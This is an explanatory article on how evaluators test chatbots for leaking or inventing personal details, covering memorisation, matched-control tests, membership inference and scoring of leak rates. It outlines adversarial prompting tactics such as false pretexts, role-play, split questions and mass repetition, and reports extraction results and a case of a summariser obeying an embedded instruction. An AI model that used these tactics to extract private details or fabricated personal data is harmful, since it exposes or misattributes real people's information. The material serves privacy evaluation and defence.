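# Testing whether chatbots leak or invent personal details under adversarial prompting

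## How personal details get into a chatbot's answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write their answers with a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, much of it about people. Chatbots sometimes give out real private details, such as a person's mobile number or home address, and sometimes invent false ones that look just as real. Researchers, journalists and the chatbots' developers test for both failures by trying to provoke them and checking the answers against independent records.

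The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *personal data* defines the term as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The information need not be secret or even correct, so a wrong phone number attached to a named woman is still personal data about her. Personally identifiable information (PII) is a related American term, and NIST's entry *PII* lists several official definitions. In chatbot tests, PII mostly means structured details such as email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses, which software can spot by their format. A leak is an answer that gives a real personal detail, attached to the right person, that the model should have withheld. A fabricated detail is one that the model made up and presented as fact about a person.

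### From web text to a chat product

In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make a better prediction more likely next time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that this process runs over millions of sentences, many of them from public web pages. In a later stage, called post-training, developers train the model to act as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and turns down some requests. Several next words are usually plausible, and the model selects among them with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

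OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may incidentally include personal information. The company excludes websites that aggregate such information, removes duplicate text and trains its models to decline requests for private details. In a separate privacy brochure, OpenAI describes a tool that masks personal details in the remaining text.

A language model can memorise a passage from its training text, meaning that its weights encode the passage so strongly that the model reproduces it. The weights do not store documents as files, and the company maintains that its models keep no copies of their training text and do not "copy and paste" from it. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) recovered 2,934 distinct real email addresses and phone numbers from seven older open models whose training data they could inspect.

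A finished chat product adds software around the model. Filters may block a request or a draft answer. A search tool fetches web pages while the user waits and adds their text to the model's input. Many products also have a memory, which *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) defines as fragments of a user's earlier input that the system brings back to personalise a later answer. Evaluators have to control for these additions. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create or update memories, so a tester who uses them avoids mistaking a detail entered in one session for a leak in the next.

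### Five routes to an answer

A personal detail can appear in a chatbot's answer because the model memorised it in training, inferred it from cues, retrieved it by search, copied it from the conversation or invented it.

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Makhlouf and colleagues worked with the Enron corpus, a public collection of about half a million emails from the collapsed American energy company, which was part of their models' training data. Their prompts recovered three of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in that data, and about one in four of the 4,422 that occurred at least fifty times. An address in an email signature easily occurs that often, since every reply quotes it again.

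A chatbot can also infer a detail that nobody stated. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. Inferring contact details usually means completing a pattern. If a company's email addresses all take the form of first name, dot, surname, a model can construct an employee's correct address without having seen it. A mobile number isn't linked to its owner's name in this way, so a correct one is much harder to explain as a guess.

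A chatbot that uses retrieval can reveal details about a person even if its weights contain nothing about them. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) shows ChatGPT's deep research tool finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. This matters because people often use pets' names as answers to password-recovery questions.

Personal details in the conversation come from the user's messages, files, connected accounts, or saved memory. The assistant can leak these details by sharing them with the wrong audience, for instance by putting a user's medical history in an email to an employer. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reviews several tests for such leaks, including PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark in which leading models of the time leaked private information in over 25% of interactions.

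Chatbots invent personal details because of the way they generate text. Given the start of a sentence that calls for an email address, a model will nearly always supply something that looks like one, whether or not the address exists. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models may produce inaccurate attributes when the context offers little to identify the person. Models also invent details about people they have plenty of text about. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models write about their own users and found that they attributed details the user had neither stated nor implied, at rates of 35% to 49%. In the paper's illustration, a software engineer mentions rock climbing and a cat, and the model adds a minimalist apartment and a taste for indie rock. A detail is inferred rather than invented if the cues support it, but evaluators will not always agree on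 whether they do.

Researchers disagree about which route deserves the most attention. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, while 0.2% dealt with gathering scattered public facts about a person. They think this attention is misallocated, partly because models rarely reproduce text that appears only a few times in pre-training. The Enron figures support this for rare text, but are less reassuring about phone numbers and addresses, which people repeat in signatures, page footers and directories. Mireshghallah and Li's list of incident types includes breaches at the provider, which don't involve the model, but has no entry for invented details.

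### What adversarial prompting assumes

Adversarial prompting here means writing requests to obtain a personal detail that the model should withhold. An attacker may offer a false pretext, assign the model a fictional role, split one forbidden question into several harmless ones, or imitate the layout of a document that would normally contain the detail. Some attacks simply repeat the request many times. An adversarial test measures how well the safeguards resist such attacks, but it is a poor guide to how often leaks occur in everyday use, because ordinary users also receive other people's details without seeking them.

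The result depends partly on what the evaluator assumes the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues model an informed stranger who starts with a full name and an affiliation, both easy to find on an academic profile, and wants everything else about that one person. Makhlouf and colleagues model someone who will take anybody's details. They varied this attacker's knowledge from the bare format of an email to the first twelve words of a real training message. For GPT-J-6B, the largest model they tested, blank email headers yielded an average of 374 real addresses per run and real training text yielded 413, so the extra knowledge made little difference. It mattered more for phone numbers, where the count rose from 76 to 180. They searched only the text the model added, so that a detail the attacker had typed could not count as a disclosure.

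The number of attempts matters because answers vary. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that discloses a number once in a thousand attempts will look safe to an evaluator who asks once, but an attacker who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting it. The attacker may also collect hundreds of wrong numbers, and needs a way to identify the right one. Makhlouf and colleagues allowed 5,000 prompts per run and repeated every run three times.

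The remaining assumption is how much access the attacker has. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only send queries and read the replies, from white-box attackers, who know the model's architecture and weights. Most people who might look up a neighbour or a former partner have black-box access to a commercial product. When testing for attackers like these, the evaluator must also specify whether search and memory were on, since a test of the model alone will miss whatever those features contribute.

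### One request, seven outcomes

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the phone number of Ingrid Vasko, a fictional veterinary nurse. He knows her full name and the clinic where she works.

| Outcome | What he receives | Whom it harms | How to class it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No number | Usually nobody; the man, if he had a good reason to reach her | Refusal |
| Correct and private | The mobile number she gives only to friends | Ingrid | Leak |
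| Correct but already public | A number that anyone can find online | Nobody, if she advertises it for work; Ingrid, if a data broker posted it | Leak or proper answer, depending on the setting |
| Correct but outdated | A number she gave up three years ago | Whoever has the number now; Ingrid, if it helps someone trace or impersonate her | Outdated disclosure |
| Real but belonging to someone else | The number of a man listed beside her on a web page | That man, who gets her calls | Misattribution |
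| Invented and unassigned | A plausible number with no subscriber | The man who asked, who wastes a call | Fabricated detail |
| Invented but by chance assigned | A made-up number that happens to be in use | The stranger who answers | Fabricated detail |

Several of these outcomes have occurred in practice. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes ChatGPT giving out a reporter's old address and phone number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that the two chatbots listed a Spanish engineer's personal number as the number for pharmacies and shops, and he received calls meant for them.

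The public number is the hardest to classify. Many researchers approach it through contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) summarizes the theory as the claim that privacy is appropriate information flow. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. Ingrid's work number, which her clinic prints for pet owners, and her home number, which a data broker sells, are both "public", but the broker ignores the terms the clinic set.

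OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models' behaviour, takes a similar position. It tells the assistant to refuse requests for private or sensitive information even if it is available online, and says that what counts as private depends partly on context. For example, the assistant may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. People can still dispute such judgements. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises existing tests for fixing the norms in advance, based on legal codes, surveys or the test designers' own opinions. An evaluator who reports leaks should therefore state which details the model should have withheld, and why.

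Evaluators need to distinguish these outcomes because each needs a different fix. If the model memorised Ingrid's number, the developer can remove duplicates or mask such details before training the next model. Neither step helps if the number came from a live search. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reports that OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training pages and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search. A site that blocks only GPTBot therefore leaves its pages open to search. If the number came from saved memory, the fix is better memory controls. If the model invented the number, there is nothing to delete from the training data, and the developer has to train the model to reply that it doesn't have one. Training the model to refuse can stop all of these answers, but any memorised number stays in the weights, and a different prompt may still extract it.

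In three of the rows, dialling the number may reach a stranger. The system may have given out a number that Ingrid used to have, attached the stranger's real number to her name, or made up a number that happens to work. The stranger wouldn't know which of these happened, so calling can't distinguish the cases. The evaluator needs evidence of where the number came from, which means looking for proof that the model memorised it and checking the pages that the search tool fetched.

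Counting every plausible detail as a leak can greatly overstate how much a model leaks. Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model of an earlier generation, 5,000 prompts per run that asked for contact details in general terms. On average it wrote 1,632 distinct strings formatted as email addresses, of which 27 matched real addresses in the Enron data. Of 939 strings formatted as phone numbers, 15 matched. The raw count would thus be about sixty times the verified one. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers checked only against the Enron data, and the model could have picked up real addresses from the many other sources in its training data.

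A count can also be too low. An evaluator who records only whether the chatbot revealed Ingrid's own current number will count a response as a failed attack even if it gave out the number of the engineer who gets calls meant for a pharmacy.

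## What an output can prove about memorisation

A correct phone number from a chatbot is evidence of memorisation only if a model that had never seen the number would have been unlikely to produce it. Researchers have developed ways to estimate this likelihood, mostly using long passages of ordinary prose. But personal details are much shorter, and some are easy to guess.

### Three kinds of memorisation

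Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, define three kinds of memorisation according to the prompt that recovers the detail:

- In verbatim memorisation, the model completes the detail when the prompt contains the exact text that preceded it in training. For Ingrid Vasko, the fictional veterinary nurse, that text might be the first lines of her email signature. A test of this kind is a true-prefix attack.
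- In associative memorisation, the model supplies the detail when the prompt contains information about the person, such as her name.
- In extractable memorisation, the detail appears in response to a generic request, for example to list some phone numbers, that doesn't mention the person at all.

Only someone with the training text can run a true-prefix attack, which usually means the developer or a researcher working with open data. A former partner looking for Ingrid would start from her name, and a spammer would make generic requests. In the largest model that Luo and colleagues tested, true prefixes and names both extracted only three of the same email addresses, and neither method extracted any of the details that generic requests did. A model that does well on one of these tests could therefore do badly on another.

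All three definitions count a correct answer as memorisation, which is a problem if the model could have given the same answer without having seen the detail.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use a deliberately bad test to show that reproducing training data doesn't prove memorisation. They gave passages from Wikipedia to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, and asked it to repeat them word for word. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff, which it can't have memorised. In both cases it was copying from the prompt. An evaluator who tested only the training passages might have mistaken this copying for extraction on an enormous scale.

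More sophisticated methods can have the same flaw. One published method searches automatically for a short prompt that makes the model output a longer target text, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. With a modified version of this method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B, an older open model, to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

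Cooper and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean that a model gives a particular training text an unusually high probability. The baseline for what is unusual comes from similar text that the model has never seen.

### The matched comparison

Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the candidates, which are texts that the evaluator knows or suspects were in the training data.
2. Collect controls, which are texts the model can't have memorised. The evaluator should select them in the same way as the candidates and match them on source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score.
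3. Fix one procedure before looking at any scores, and apply it to candidates and controls alike. The procedure includes the model, the prompts, the settings for choosing the next word and the method of scoring. The score is typically the probability that the model produces the text.
4. Use the controls' scores to set a threshold. If a candidate scores above it, the evaluator can claim that the model memorised the text. Otherwise, the evaluator makes no claim.

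The threshold comes from a conformal test, a statistical method that uses only the ranking of the scores. For *N* controls, the candidate's p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose an evaluator has 99 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that the test may wrongly flag one in twenty texts that the model never saw. The p-value must be at most 5/100, so no more than four controls can match or beat the candidate's score, and the candidate must beat the fifth-highest control. If three controls match or beat it, p is 4% and the candidate passes. If it ties with the fifth-highest control, at least five controls match or beat it, so p is at least 6% and it fails.

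The test works because an unseen candidate would be just like another control. Its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This is true however the scores are distributed. The evaluator also doesn't have to anticipate every way a prompt might help the model. For example, when the model is simply copying from the prompt, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and no candidate passes.

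The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, the p-value cannot be lower than 1%, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. The rate also applies to each candidate separately, so an evaluator who tests 1,000 unseen texts at 5% should expect up to about 50 false claims. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a standard correction for multiple tests, 5,000 controls can keep the chance of any false claim to 5% for at most 250 candidates. Someone who scans a whole directory for memorised phone numbers would need far more controls.

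#### When the controls are wrong

Badly matched controls can make the test too lenient. Suppose the candidates are staff email addresses that follow a company's usual pattern, and the controls are personal addresses with nicknames and random digits. The controls will score low because they are hard to predict, so the threshold will be low too. Many candidates will then pass even if the model never saw them. The formula will still give a false-positive rate of 5%, but that rate applies only to texts like the controls.

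The opposite error is to include controls that were in the training data. They tend to score high, which raises the threshold and hides real memorisation. A recent date is not enough to show that a text is new to the model. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 controls from Wikipedia entries dated after the model's training cutoff, but found that 12 contained older text. Removing those 12 raised the estimated memorisation rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

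Even with good controls, a text can fail the test although the model has memorised it. A different prompt or setting might have brought it out, or the text might be so predictable that the controls score just as high. If a developer reports that no phone numbers passed, this shows only that one procedure didn't reveal any memorised numbers.

Some researchers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation in general, because models can complete text they never saw. Cooper and colleagues respond that these researchers did not remove near-copies of training text from their supposedly unseen passages, so some of the completions may have been memorised. They also argue that the objection doesn't apply to a calibrated test, because the controls already show how often a model completes unseen text.

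### The Wikipedia result

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has had no post-training. The candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage (about 37 words, since a token can be a word or part of one) and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original.

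When the ending was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced it exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive floor calculated from the controls was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions reflect predictability rather than memorisation. An evaluator who tested only training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorisation. The comparison doesn't show which matching passages belong to that quarter.

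Longer endings gave fewer matches but better evidence:

| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | Rate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The figure of 0.04% comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

Cooper and colleagues also scored each ending by its probability, which is more informative than checking only whether it matched. To keep the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, they had to set the threshold for 10-token endings at 0.95, because the model gave very high probabilities to some endings that were not in its training data. For 50-token endings, a threshold of about 0.000009 was enough. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they could attribute 2.64% of the longer endings to memorisation, compared with 1.06% of the shorter ones.

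### Applying this to personal details

Researchers commonly count an output as extraction only if it matches at least 50 tokens of training data. Hardly any phone numbers or email addresses are that long, so applying this rule strictly would exclude the details people most want to protect. Length is also only a rough guide to how hard a text is to predict, and it can be misleading for personal details.

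Suppose Ingrid's email address is ingrid.vasko@example.com, and the attacker knows her name and her clinic's domain. If half of all clinics use this format, a model could be right half the time just by completing the pattern. But if the attacker wants her phone number, and it is ten random digits, a model that has never seen it has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. A correct phone number is therefore far stronger evidence of memorisation than a correct email address, even though the phone number has only ten characters and the email address has 24.

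Real phone numbers are less random than this. If the attacker knows the three-digit area code, seven digits remain, and the chance of a correct guess is one in ten million. If the prompt also includes the clinic's main number, and staff numbers differ from it only in the last two digits, the chance is one in a hundred. Evaluators should therefore consider only the part of the detail that can't be inferred from the prompt. When Luo and colleagues limited how much of the target the prompt revealed, recovery fell to nearly zero.

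The chance of a lucky match also depends on what counts as a match. Suppose an evaluator checks the model's answers against a list of 10,000 real phone numbers in one area code. A random seven-digit guess has a one in a thousand chance of being on the list, so 1,000 invented numbers should produce about one match by luck. If the evaluator counts only numbers that the model attached to the right person, lucky matches are very rare.

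Controls are easier to make for phone numbers than for email addresses. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities could keep Ingrid's area code, replace the other digits at random and remove any numbers that appear in the training data. If her real number scores higher than 999 of these, p is 0.1%. The test assumes the phone company assigned her digits roughly at random, so it wouldn't work for a number a business chose because it is easy to remember. For email addresses, the controls could be addresses that similar organisations created after the training cutoff for people with equally common names, or addresses for people who don't exist.

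*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models reproduced email addresses more often than IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, and IP addresses more often than phone numbers. The two largest models reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses exactly. Differences in predictability would produce this order, but so would memorisation if email addresses are repeated more often in the training data. Telling these explanations apart would require matched controls.

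*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined why a language model gives out some email addresses but not others with the same first name. A simple statistical model could largely predict which ones from how much the addresses overlapped with other text and how common their surnames and domains were. The researchers had extracted 94% of the addresses that the statistical model picked out, and it picked out 87% of all those they had extracted. Familiar patterns seem to make an address easier to extract, so it may be wrong to treat every extracted address as either purely memorised or purely guessed.

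### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The evaluator supplies the text, so the model doesn't have to write it. The evaluator then computes a score from the probabilities the model gives to the text's words, and guesses that the text was in the training data if the score is high enough. Ingrid might try this to find out whether a developer used a web page about her.

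The guesses are not very accurate. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on models from the OLMo 2 family, after matching the training and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best methods averaged only 0.68.

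Stronger methods have not helped much so far. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained many extra models for comparison. Their method worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. For passages containing email addresses, Luo and colleagues found AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.60 with eight methods. Ingrid could learn very little about her own page from such a test.

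Some of the better results in earlier work came from badly matched sets of training and unseen texts. If all the training texts are from before 2017 and the unseen ones are from after 2023, a method can do well by recognising the period. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two sets, the AUC changed by as much as 0.42. "Blind" methods never consult the model, so they can't be measuring memorisation, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that they can beat published attacks on some benchmarks.

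*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes earlier evidence that a text's vulnerability to membership inference does not directly correlate with its vulnerability to extraction. A model that resists membership inference may therefore still be vulnerable to extraction.

### Measuring extraction risk through an API

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, explain why the risks of membership inference and extraction can differ. Membership inference depends on how much the training data raised the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how high that probability is, whatever the reason.

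Differential privacy provides an example. It is a training technique that adds noise to limit how much any single record can affect the model, and a parameter called ε sets the limit. If the probability of producing a detail is *p*₀ without the record, then with the record it is at most:

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/*p*₀)

This leaves out a small term that allows for rare failures. With a strict limit of ε = 0.1, the bound is about 52% if a model could guess Ingrid's email address half the time without her record. The guarantee works as intended, since her record makes almost no difference, but anyone who asks still has about an even chance of getting her address. The same guarantee protects a random ten-digit phone number much better, with a bound of about one in nine billion.

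Liu and colleagues therefore propose to measure extraction by how many attempts it takes. They consider attackers who use an API, an interface through which software sends prompts to a model and receives its answers. An API satisfies (*l*, *b*)-inextractability if an attacker would need at least 2^*b* attempts on average to obtain any protected sequence of *l* tokens. If each attempt has probability *p* of extracting the easiest sequence, then *b* is −log₂ *p*. For example, *b* = 10 means about a thousand attempts and *b* = 32 means about four billion. The measure uses the easiest sequence because the average probability can be low even when one person's number is easy to extract.

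The probability of a sequence depends on the settings for choosing the next token, which some APIs let users change. A test with one fixed setting can miss a great deal of memorised text. In one experiment, the model could choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step. The share of passages extracted levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts, because any passage containing a token outside the top 40 had a probability of zero.

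The rank of each correct token in the model's list of likely next tokens sets an upper limit on that token's probability. If a token is fifth on the list, four others are at least as likely, so its probability can't be more than one in five. This limit holds across the usual sampling settings because changing them does not change the order of the list. The probability of the whole sequence is at most the product of the limits for its tokens. Suppose a phone number consists of four tokens, ranked first, first, second and fifth. The limit is 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/5, or one in ten, so an attacker using this prompt would need at least ten attempts on average.

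This calculation is easier for a developer than for an outside evaluator because it requires the correct text, the text that precedes it, and the rank or probability of every token. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of API documentation, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude returned none. Liu and colleagues tested the estimate on open models with at most eight billion parameters, so they have not shown how well it works on a commercial chatbot with filters.

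An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate the probability of a detail by repeating the prompt and counting how often the detail appears. If it never appears in 1,000 independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.3% per attempt, for that prompt and those settings. An attacker who can make a million attempts could still extract the detail even if its probability is far below 0.3%.

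Even such an attacker could not extract all memorised text. Cooper and colleagues compared Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a novel he published after the model's training cutoff. They concluded that the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model had a 95% chance of reproducing word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage right at their threshold for memorisation would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

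They therefore define extractable memorisation more narrowly than Luo and colleagues do. The text must pass the matched comparison, and an attacker must be able to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. Ingrid's email address might fail the matched comparison because it is so easy to guess, but revealing it would still be a leak if the chatbot should have withheld it.

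## How answers are scored

A privacy test can produce thousands of chatbot answers, which the evaluator has to reduce to a number such as "6% of attempts leaked a real detail". This takes five steps:

1. Find the answers that contain a detail of the right kind, such as a phone number.
2. Check each detail against ground truth, meaning an independent record. This might be a directory, the person's own confirmation, or a list of planted details that the evaluator made up and put in the model's prompt or training data.
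3. Decide whose detail it is.
4. Classify the remaining answers as refusals, partial answers or answers with no detail.
5. Divide by a stated total, such as the number of attempts or the number of people.

Evaluators need to decide in advance how to score partial answers. If a chatbot gives the first seven digits of Ingrid Vasko's ten-digit phone number, only 1,000 numbers remain to try. *PrivacyBench* (2025), a test of personalised assistants, would not count this as a leak, because it requires an answer to reveal the core of a secret completely and explicitly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of how researchers score attacks, uses a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counts everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. Because the scale measures compliance rather than accuracy, it would count a confidently invented phone number as a successful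 attack.

### Finding the details

Pattern matching looks for strings of a particular shape, such as ten digits in a row. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to label words as people, places or organisations from their context. A judge model is a language model instructed to find personal details or to decide whether an answer is a leak. Human raters can do either task, but slowly.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared three free tools on text they had filled with made-up details, so they knew what the tools should find. They used 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, with problems such as typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio combines pattern matching with named-entity recognition, and Qwen2.5-3B is a small language model. The table gives each tool's recall, the share of the details in the text that it found.

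| Type of detail | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen2.5-3B, tidy text | Qwen2.5-3B, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Email address | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| US Social Security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Credit card number | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Person's name | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Location | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |

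The remaining tool, spaCy, only does named-entity recognition. It scored the same as Presidio on names and locations because Presidio uses it for those. Qwen missed so many credit card numbers mainly because it labelled them as Social Security numbers, an error that matters less to an evaluator who wants to find any leaked number. About a quarter of Presidio's detections were wrong, compared with 8% of Qwen's. The scoring was generous, since a detection counted even if it only partly overlapped the right words, but an evaluator needs the whole detail to check it against a record.

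A detector can do well on such tests and still flag a lot of harmless text, so *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) adjusts each detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 100,000 real chatbot conversations before comparing recall. Chatbots also often give placeholders or examples, and pattern matching can't tell a real number from one that only shows the format. *REDACT* (2026) reports that no earlier public benchmark recorded whether a detail was actually disclosed, hypothetical, redacted or only partly exposed.

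### Names that models miss

To decide whom a detail belongs to, a detector usually has to recognise a name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Albanir, for example, is a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. The researchers put each name into five two-sentence texts where it could refer to either a person or a thing, making about 60,000 test items. For comparison, they used 200 popular American first names.

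Eleven of the 12 language models found at least 96% of the popular names. All 12 did so less reliably on the ambiguous names, finding between 59% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 87% (Llama 3.1 8B), although about one in twenty of the names Llama reported was wrong. GPT-5 found 72% overall but only 12% of the names that resembled minerals. Flair, a conventional named-entity recogniser, found 83% with no false alarms. The newer Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93%, also with no false alarms.

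Human raters also struggled to identify people's names. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised 97% of ordinary names but only 66% of a set of ambiguous names that models often got wrong. They also mistook 40% of the non-human names for people's names.

Pham and colleagues tested the prompts behind Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising user conversations without personal details. Ambiguous names appeared in 3.9% of the summaries. When the user's text also included a request to keep the name intact, the rate rose to 18.2%, apparently because the model treated the request as an instruction to itself. A judge model could make the same mistake, since adversarial prompts and the answers to them often contain instructions.

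An evaluator who tests a fixed list of people can avoid much of this problem by searching the answers for their exact names. The problem matters more in open-ended tests, where a missed name can make a leaked phone number seem to belong to nobody.

### How reliable judges are

Judge models do well on privacy answers when the evaluator tells them exactly which details to look for. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a judge agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 157 protected details and 92.0% of 50 whole tasks (95% confidence interval: 81.2% to 96.8%). The paper attributes the high agreement largely to clear rules about what each task protects. *MuPPET* (2026), a test of assistants in group conversations, found 94% to 96% agreement in a check of 103 answers.

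The remaining errors can raise or lower a measured leak rate. The judge in PrivacyBench matched a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations but sometimes flagged partial disclosures that the test's strict rule excluded. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tests workplace assistants, the judge matched the majority of three annotators 88% of the time and tended to miss subtle disclosures. *CI-Work* therefore presents its leak rates as lower bounds.

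Agreement is weaker when the judge has to decide what is private. For *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people and 13 language models to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Agreement among the people was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Many models came close to the average human rating, though they tended to rate texts as more private than people did. Such a model can approximate average opinion but may not reflect the views of the person whose details are being judged. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that leading judge models disagreed substantially with one another, and that showing them human annotations for the same prompt improved agreement.

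Answers to adversarial prompts are harder to judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked judges against human labels on 596 answers to harmful requests. A specialised classifier found 97% of the successful attacks, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. Three general chat models generally raised fewer false alarms, but the best found only 65% of the successful attacks and another found 6%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results from 6,642 human-labelled answers. One judge's AUC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. That test was unusually hard because it included only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. Both studies covered harmful content in general, so their error rates may not apply to phone numbers and addresses.

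Even a good judge can greatly overstate a rare problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose a chatbot leaks in 1% of attempts, and the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The measured rate will be about 5.9%, and about five out of six flagged answers will be false alarms. An evaluator can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged detail against ground truth. To estimate how many leaks the judge missed, the evaluator also has to check a sample of the unflagged answers.

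### One set of answers, several results

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator tries to get private contact details for 100 people, with 10 attempts for each. Of the 1,000 answers, 300 contain one detail in the right format, 600 are refusals and 100 are neither. Using records, the evaluator confirms that 60 of the 300 details are true, belong to the right person and should have stayed private. These 60 leaks involve 20 people. The evaluator also sends 200 harmless requests, such as for a clinic's public number, and the chatbot refuses 30 of them.

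| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format-match rate | Answers with a detail in the right format / attempts | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Precision of disclosed details | True details / details in the right format | 60 / 300 = 20% |
| Verified leak rate per attempt | Attempts with a verified leak / attempts | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |
| Verified leak rate per person | People with at least one verified leak / people tested | 20 / 100 = 20% |
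| Attack success rate | Attempts that the scoring rule counts as successful / adversarial attempts | 30% or 6%, depending on the rule |
| Refusal rate | Refusals / requests | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| Wrongful refusal rate | Refusals of harmless requests / harmless requests | 30 / 200 = 15% |

The headline result could truthfully be 30%, 6% or 20%. Two different measures happen to equal 20%. One is the share of people who had a detail exposed, and the other is the share of the 300 details that would be useful to an attacker who collected them all. If the evaluator left refusals out of the total, the leak rate per attempt would be 60 out of 400, or 15%, rather than 6%.

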